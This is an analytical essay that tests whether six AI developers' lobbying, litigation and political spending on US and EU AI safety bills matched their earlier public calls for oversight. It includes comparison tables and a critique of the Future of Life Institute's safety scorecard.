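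**A national standard.** OpenAI calls its strategy reverse federalism. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports that the company hired three people for state policy: Jessica Schumer for the Northeast, Caulder Harvill-Childs for the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan for cyber defence. The regional hires suggest that OpenAI doesn't expect Congress to settle everything soon. Axios also credits OpenAI with influencing California's and New York's transparency laws, which would give it a reason to want other states to copy them. O'Leary used the same reasoning about children's safety, predicting that SB 1119 would "set the standard".

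Of the six explanations, this one covers the longest period of OpenAI's conduct, from the June agenda to the September endorsements. In 2025 Lehane had taken the proposed federal moratorium as a sign of "how seriously Congress is taking this issue", according to Forlini. When Congress failed to pass preemption, the states became the more promising way to get uniform rules. The breach, rather than this strategy, explains why OpenAI asked California alone to amend SB 53 in August, a change that would have made the state laws less alike, at least for a while.

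OpenAI's response to California's proposals in January should reveal more about its motives than anything it did in 2026. If Becerra proposes a state shutdown power and baseline standards for every AI company, California will again have gone further than New York and Illinois. If OpenAI mainly wants state laws to match, it will probably ask him to drop those provisions or wait for Congress. If its models' capabilities changed its mind, it has good reason to accept the shutdown power even in one state, though it could still object to covering small companies. Its response will be stronger evidence if it comes before the legislature votes.

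## How each company's conduct compares with its statements on oversight

OpenAI's requests in September 2026 were closer to Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 than to anything the company requested in between. Critics call OpenAI's conduct in those years hypocritical. Whether they are right depends on what the company had promised. The same applies to its rivals, and a developer that never asked for binding rules does not break a promise by opposing them.

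### What the companies said they wanted

Altman asked for more oversight than California, New York or Illinois has since required. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, called regulation "essential" and urged the government to consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". At the hearing he proposed a licensing agency that could also "take that license away", according to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*. He told Senator John Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before release and that independent experts should audit the results, according to a transcript excerpt on HygoNews.

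In 2025, Altman told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and he opposed requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* that he barely referred to AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023.

In July 2023, Dario Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee as Altman. He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes and said that new ones should have to pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before the public could use them. He also warned that the science of testing was immature. Microsoft's Brad Smith had proposed similarly strict oversight that May, in a plan for a new agency that would license the most capable models and the data centres running them.

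Google's statements were vaguer. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was too important not to regulate, and not to regulate well. But in 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator, so its later support for "existing regulations" was not new.

Elon Musk wrote in his 2024 post on SB 1047 that he had advocated AI regulation for more than twenty years. xAI itself has said very little. Meta has called for "balanced regulation" but is not known to have asked for binding rules on frontier models.

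In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among seven companies that voluntarily promised the White House to have their models tested internally and externally before release. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered much the same issues. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all five and xAI made voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they had set. These commitments concerned the companies' own behaviour, so a company could keep all of them and still oppose a law that made them compulsory.

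Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft asked for binding rules on the most capable models. Google asked for regulation in general, as did Musk personally, and Meta asked for neither.

### Four tests

1. Did the company back a bill that did what it had asked for in general terms? The bill need not copy the company's proposal, but it should contain some of the same duties.
2. Did its lobbying match its public position? Spending totals can't answer this. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, gives a record $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together in the second. This test has to rely instead on letters, drafts and lawsuits.
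3. Did money fairly attributable to the company go to opponents of such bills?
4. Did its support hold when it was costly? Support costs a company something if the rule adds duties it doesn't already meet, delays its products or angers people who can hurt it.

In the table, "yes" always counts in the company's favour. High confidence means public documents settle the point, and medium means they can be read another way. Low means the verdict depends on trade association membership or on a lack of evidence.

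| Company | Backed a bill like its own proposal? | Lobbying matched its public position? | Kept its money from opponents of such bills? | Support held when costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No in 2024, yes in 2026: opposed SB 1047, backed SB 315 (high) | Partly: said it did not oppose SB 53, but sought a way around most of it (medium) | Yes for the company, though its president and his wife gave $25 million (medium) | No in 2025; partly in 2026, when it backed audits (medium) |
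| Anthropic | Mostly: backed SB 53 and SB 315, hesitated over SB 1047, criticised the RAISE Act (high) | Partly: fought the moratorium, then circulated a weak bill to override state laws (medium) | Yes: gave $40 million to a group that wants stronger rules (medium) | Partly: angered the White House, but weakened its own pause pledge (medium) |
| Google | No: opposed SB 1047 and is not known to have endorsed a later state law (medium) | Partly: favoured regulation, but sought preemption without listing federal duties (medium) | Partly: no known super PAC gift, but helps fund groups that fought the bills (low) | Not tested: gave no bill its support |
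| Microsoft | No: proposed licences, then backed a framework with waivers from federal rules (medium) | Unclear: few of its private requests are public (low) | Yes, as far as anyone knows (low) | No: dropped its call for licences once Washington turned against regulation (medium) |
| Meta | Not tested: made no such proposal | Mostly: complained about state rules in public and lobbied against them (medium) | Not tested: its $65 million broke no promise | Not tested |
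| xAI | Once: Musk backed SB 1047 (high) | Partly: Musk wants regulation, but xAI sued three states over other AI laws (medium) | Yes, as far as anyone knows (low) | Unclear: SB 1047 could have bound xAI, but Musk's support was one post (low) |

None of the entries in Meta's row is a "no," which shows a limit of these tests. They measure consistency, so the companies that promised the most can fail them most easily. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had done far more than Meta to support state safety laws, yet it has a worse record of contradicting its own statements.

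### OpenAI against its own plan

Altman gave Kennedy a three-part plan, and OpenAI's later positions are easy to compare with it.

| Altman's request, 2023 | SB 1047, opposed in 2024 | OpenAI's federal proposal, March 2025 | SB 315, backed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences that an agency can withdraw | None, but courts could order compliance | None | None |
| Tests a model must pass before release | Developer's own tests, and no release at an unreasonable risk | Voluntary tests | Developer's own tests |
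| Independent audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

Of the three bills, SB 1047 was the closest to what Altman had wanted, and it was milder in most respects, so OpenAI had little basis for objecting that it was too strict. But Jason Kwon's argument that Congress should write the rules was fair, because Altman had proposed a US or global agency rather than fifty state ones.

That argument doesn't explain why OpenAI asked the federal government itself for a voluntary partnership in March 2025. This request is the clearest inconsistency in OpenAI's record.

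In an earlier case, OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2023 to weaken parts of the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of developers' safety practices. The company argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses. The act was a single law for the European Union, so OpenAI could not justify its lobbying by citing a patchwork of laws. It could say that GPT-4 fell below the threshold Altman had in mind for licences, which is possible, since he never gave a number.

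OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits the 2023 testimony much better, but the cost of the rules it backed is still mostly in the future.

### Anthropic's lapses

Anthropic has the best record of the six companies on these tests, but partly because SB 53 moved closer to the terms Anthropic wanted and placed little burden on the company.

Anthropic's record looks worse when measured against Amodei's testimony. In 2023 he wanted models to be required to pass tests before release. A year later, Anthropic asked California's legislature to cut back the state's power to act before a disaster. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, doesn't require models to pass any test. The company returned to something like Amodei's standard only in its June 2026 framework, and its draft federal bill that October fell short of it again.

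Anthropic also handled the RAISE Act poorly. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, though the company took no official position. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored it with Bores, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Anthropic's complaint was much like the one a16z makes about every such law, even though this bill set out to do what Amodei had asked for. Clark's objection to large fines for minor violations was stronger, and New York later reduced the fines.

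Anthropic's change to its own safety policy is the lapse that bears most directly on oversight. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, and it told Anthropic to reverse the change made in version 3.0. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) infers that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. Anthropic rightly argued for SB 53 on the ground that competition tempts companies to drop their promises, and its own policy became an example of this.

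In 2025, Anthropic preferred a federal law but opposed wiping out state laws before one existed. Those positions are compatible, so the institute is too harsh in treating Anthropic's remark that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level" as a departure from its earlier support for state authority.

Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium that year put it at odds with a White House that could hurt its business, and David Sacks publicly attacked the company. Anthropic kept its position on state laws throughout, so its record on the fourth test is mixed rather than bad.

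### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google and Meta mostly left the later fights to trade associations. The Future of Life Institute records that CCIA, to which both belong, opposed SB 315. It also lists Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA as groups through which Meta opposed the RAISE Act. An association doesn't always speak for its members, but by 2026 Google and Meta had seen theirs repeatedly oppose frontier safety bills. Either company could easily have said it disagreed, as OpenAI eventually did about Leading the Future.

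Google's conduct differs most from the statements of its senior leadership. The head of Google DeepMind, like the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, has said that he would support a pause in frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these offers depend on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. Such an offer requires nothing of a company until all the others accept it. Supporting SB 53 would have required a small concession from Google, and the company registered no position on the bill.

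Microsoft's row has the least evidence, partly because the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade the company, but the evidence available looks bad. Smith proposed licences in 2023, then sat beside Altman in May 2025 and asked for minimal regulation. That September, Ted Cruz listed Microsoft as a supporter of a framework with waivers from federal rules. Smith had reasons to value American competitiveness, but he is not known to have explained what was wrong with his earlier plan.

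### xAI's lawsuits

xAI has gone to court against three state AI laws. None is a frontier safety law, and xAI is not known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

| Law | What it does | When xAI sued | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Makes developers publish summaries of their training data | December 2025 | Judge refused to block it; xAI has appealed |
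| Colorado's AI Act | Restricted discrimination by automated systems | April 2026 | Colorado replaced it; enforcement paused |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Bans AI tools that create fake nude images of people | July 2026 | Judge refused to block it; xAI has appealed |

The California case is the one most likely to affect frontier safety laws. xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. In March the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had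 not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

If xAI wins on the ground that a state can't force a developer to publicly describe its own work, a company could use the ruling to attack SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and risk summaries. California would reply that SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, and that protecting the public from disasters is a stronger interest than helping artists find out who used their drawings. The case could still weaken SB 53, which xAI has never publicly opposed.

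Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, were working to comply with AB 2013, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law.

xAI got the most out of Colorado, where no judge ever ruled on its arguments. It claimed that the act compelled speech and would make it alter its model, Grok, to reflect the state's views on diversity. The state's governor and attorney general already had doubts about the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and the attorney general together asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines, and that a magistrate judge then paused enforcement.

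According to the law firm Proskauer, xAI doesn't have to ask for an injunction until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing rules for the act or any law that replaces it, and enforcement can't begin until 14 days after the court decides. Colorado's replacement takes effect in January 2027, and the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the rules for late October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The lawsuit has therefore delayed enforcement of this weaker law as well as the one xAI sued over.

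Minnesota's law carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the judge refused an injunction mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. The judge did not decide the free speech question, but found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply".

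One of xAI's arguments in Colorado contradicts Musk's support for SB 1047, though the subjects of these lawsuits don't. xAI complained that state regulation "in a patchwork across the country" can hamper innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026), and that complaint would apply just as well to SB 1047.

### "We support oversight, but this bill is flawed"

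Companies accused of inconsistency usually answer that wanting oversight doesn't oblige them to support a bad bill. They are right in principle, because otherwise they would have to support any bill labeled as oversight, whatever it contained.

The defence is convincing when a company says which provision is wrong, proposes a change that keeps some binding duty, and becomes more supportive once the legislature makes that change. Anthropic did all of this over SB 1047, although some of its proposed changes suited its own interests. Meta met part of the standard, because it named a real problem for downloadable models and spoke more favourably of SB 53, which avoided that problem, but it did not support SB 53.

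OpenAI proposed no changes to SB 1047 in its letter, so this defence doesn't cover it. The company has to rely on its preference for federal law, and to support that argument it needs to point to a federal bill with real duties that it backed at the time. None of the three bills Kwon named in 2024 qualifies. By the summer of 2026 the FRONTIER Act offered such duties, which makes it much harder for any developer to say it is waiting for a proper federal bill.

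### "The evidence changed, so we did"

A company that never revised its views on such a fast-moving technology would be a poor guide to policy, but almost any reversal can be presented as learning. It helps to check whether the company can point to something it didn't know before, and whether that new fact supports the direction of the change.

OpenAI's 2026 shift toward stricter rules is fairly well justified, because Lehane attributes it to more capable models, which are a good reason for such rules. Altman's shift away from oversight between 2023 and 2025 is poorly justified. Models also became much more capable in those years, so by the same reasoning he should have wanted stronger oversight. He did have new evidence about Chinese competition, and told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". That could justify faster permits or quicker tests, but it doesn't explain why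 a dangerous model should no longer need a test at all.

The weakened pause pledges are harder to judge. Some companies now say they would pause only if competitors did too. A developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, but this was just as true when the companies made their pledges. If they have learned that unilateral promises don't survive competition, that is a reason to support a law that binds everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least drawn that conclusion in public, while Google and Meta have not backed such a law at the state level.

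Political timing is another reason to doubt that Altman and Smith honestly revised their views. In 2023 senators of both parties wanted to hear about danger, and in 2025 the Republican majority wanted to hear about China. Altman and Smith told each audience roughly what it wanted to hear. A change that annoyed the people in power, such as Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, would be better evidence of honest revision.

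### Outside scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's index is the main outside assessment that covers lobbying. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and a panel of seven experts then graded each company in six areas. Each company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing, which includes policy engagement |
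|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | D |

Policy engagement is not graded separately but is one of ten headings under information sharing, which also covers things like whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its chatbot. Reviewers chose their own weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much policy engagement affected the overall grade. If every heading had counted equally, it would have made up about 1.7 per cent. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, even though the company had endorsed SB 315 in the meantime.

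The written findings are more useful than the grades. According to these findings, the reassuring messages from leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The index advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments, but doesn't give Anthropic or Meta that advice. This broadly agrees with the table of tests above.

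The index's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, the day OpenAI published its policy agenda, so it omits OpenAI's request for a tougher SB 53 and Anthropic's weak draft bill. Both would narrow the gap between the two companies. The index also contains small errors. For example, it lists Meta as an opponent of SB 1047's "licensing", but the bill that passed did not require licences.

The institute is also a campaigner. Its president, Max Tegmark, has complained that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards, according to The American Bazaar. Two of the index's headings cover whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement organised by the institute calling for a ban on superintelligence, though a company could reasonably decline to sign and still want strict laws.

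One panellist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it should at least have mentioned this one. The effect on the grades was probably small. If all seven reviewers graded an area and one marked a company a full letter too low, the company's average in that area would fall by about 0.14 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

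Other watchdogs criticize companies without scoring them. In August 2026, Public Citizen accused AI companies of "staggering and disgusting" hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). The charge fits OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 quite well, but it is unfair to the industry as a whole, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed Illinois's audits by that August.

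Campaign Legal Center names both OpenAI and Anthropic because it objects to large political spending itself. It argues that large political gifts drown out ordinary voters whatever policy the donor prefers, and it wants to overturn the legal framework that permits unlimited spending. By that standard, Anthropic's $40 million is a problem even if all of it promotes stronger oversight. A company could pass all four tests and still have too much say over the laws that govern it.
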